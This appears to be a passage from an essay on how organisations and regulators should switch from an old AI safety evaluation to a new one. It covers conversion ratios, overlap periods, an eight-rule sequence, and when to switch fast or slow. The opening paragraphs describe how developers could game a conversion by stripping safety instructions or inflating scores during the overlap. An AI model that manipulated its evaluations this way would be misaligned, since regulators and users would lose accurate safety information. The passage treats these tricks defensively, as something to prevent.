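AI developers could exploit a conversion in the same way. Suppose a regulator lets a model give in to at most 10% of dangerous requests on the old test. During the overlap, a model gives in to exactly 10% on the old test and 20% on a harder new one, so the regulator sets the new limit at 20%. If the developer had removed the product's safety instructions for the new test only, the model might have given in to 30%, and the regulator would have set the limit there. The developer could then restore the instructions and release later versions that fail 50% more often than the regulator intended to allow.

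On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would gain by making the model do unusually well on the new test during the overlap, because this would raise the score at which extra safeguards apply. Neither trick involves a false result, and a harness can change a score substantially, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

A regulator can reduce the incentive to inflate results by not letting developers set their own conversion. In the car rules, a manufacturer's own results determined its target. If 20 manufacturers of equal size had shared one ratio, a single company that inflated its values by 5% would have moved the ratio by only 0.25%. A shared ratio would have treated some manufacturers unfairly, because the new test affects different cars differently, and it would not have helped if every manufacturer inflated its values. A shared conversion suits AI tests better than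 car tests, because the pass mark for an AI test is often the same for every company.

The regulator can also base the conversion on older models or models with published weights, whose developers have less to gain. An outside assessor should run both tests with the same settings and publish both sets of results. If possible, the data should date from before developers knew it would affect the pass mark.

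### A sequence of rules for switching

The following sequence combines the procedure of San Joaquin and colleagues with the lessons of the emissions change and the methods for comparing tests described earlier.

1. Write down in advance what will trigger a review of the test. Triggers could include a confirmed leak, errors that would reverse a past decision, or a year in which every system got the same result.
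2. List every decision that depends on the old test and name a person responsible for each. The switch isn't complete until each decision has new evidence or its owner has agreed to do without.
3. Set the length of the overlap by the evidence it must produce, such as the 29 failures without a miss calculated earlier, with a final date for a decision. If the date arrives with too little evidence, the organisation can extend the overlap once or keep part of the old test.
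4. Have someone who does not answer to the developer's product team sign off on each known gap. The signature should record whether the organisation will fill the gap, keep old tasks to cover it or accept the risk.
5. Keep the old pass mark in force until someone has justified a new one. A confirmed failure on the new test can still block a release in the meantime.
6. Take the conversion out of the hands of anyone who gains from it, and publish the data behind it.
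7. Tell users how to read past results, including the date on which old passes lapse.
8. State what would reverse the switch, such as an audit that finds too many broken tasks, or a seeded fault that the old test catches and the new one misses.

The last rule is useful only if the old test still works, so the organisation has to keep the tasks, the harness, the grading instructions and at least one team that can run them. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it could not sensibly return to SWE-bench Verified, which it had already found to be contaminated. A reversal plan should therefore also specify what evidence to use if both tests turn out to be faulty.

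According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU code must set out in a safety framework, before releasing a model, what will trigger an evaluation. They could also use the framework to set out what will trigger a change of test.

Under the second rule, the hypothetical bank would have had to consider the night shift, and under the fifth, the manager could not have applied the old limit to the new test's results. The bank would have had to keep running the 200 old conversations or put a supervisor back on at night.

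### Fast or slow?

Switching quickly limits how long a broken test misleads people, but the new test may be worse in a way nobody has noticed. Suppose a company will assess ten faulty versions in the next six months. The old test misses 30% of such faults, and the new one seems to miss 15%. If that estimate is right, waiting six months would let through 1.5 more faulty versions on average than switching now. But if the new test has a blind spot and really misses 60%, switching now would let through three more than keeping the old test. Switching now is therefore better only if the chance of such a blind spot is below one in three.

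The company can avoid most of this risk by running both tests and blocking any version that either one flags. This costs more and causes more false alarms, but a blind spot in one test matters less. Running both does not help if the old test is so faulty that its flags are meaningless.

How urgent it is to stop using an old test depends on the direction of its errors.

| Fault in the old test | Test of safe behaviour, where a high score passes | Test of dangerous ability, where a low score passes |
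|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers raise scores | Unsafe models pass, so stop relying on passes at once | Some models get safeguards they don't need, so an overlap is safer |
| Overly strict grading lowers scores | Some safe models fail, so an overlap is safer | Dangerous models pass, so stop relying on passes at once |

An organisation can stop trusting the old test before it starts trusting the new one. OpenAI did both at once when it replaced Verified with Pro. When it later withdrew Pro, it left developers without a recommended test but didn't push them towards another unchecked one.

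A gap like that is tolerable for a public ranking, because readers can wait or look at other tests. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a fallback, such as treating the model as if it had failed, limiting who can use it, or adding the safeguards that a bad result would require. Such a fallback gives the company a strong reason to get the new test ready, but it also pressures assessors to approve the test too soon.

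Switching quickly makes sense when the new test is a corrected version of the old one, when the old test is clearly passing unsafe systems, or when a wrong result is easy to undo. Artificial Analysis can change its index several times a year because a buyer can choose again from the new ranking. Switching slowly makes sense when the old test is saturated but still catches failures, when the new test uses a different method, or when one missed failure could cause serious and lasting harm.
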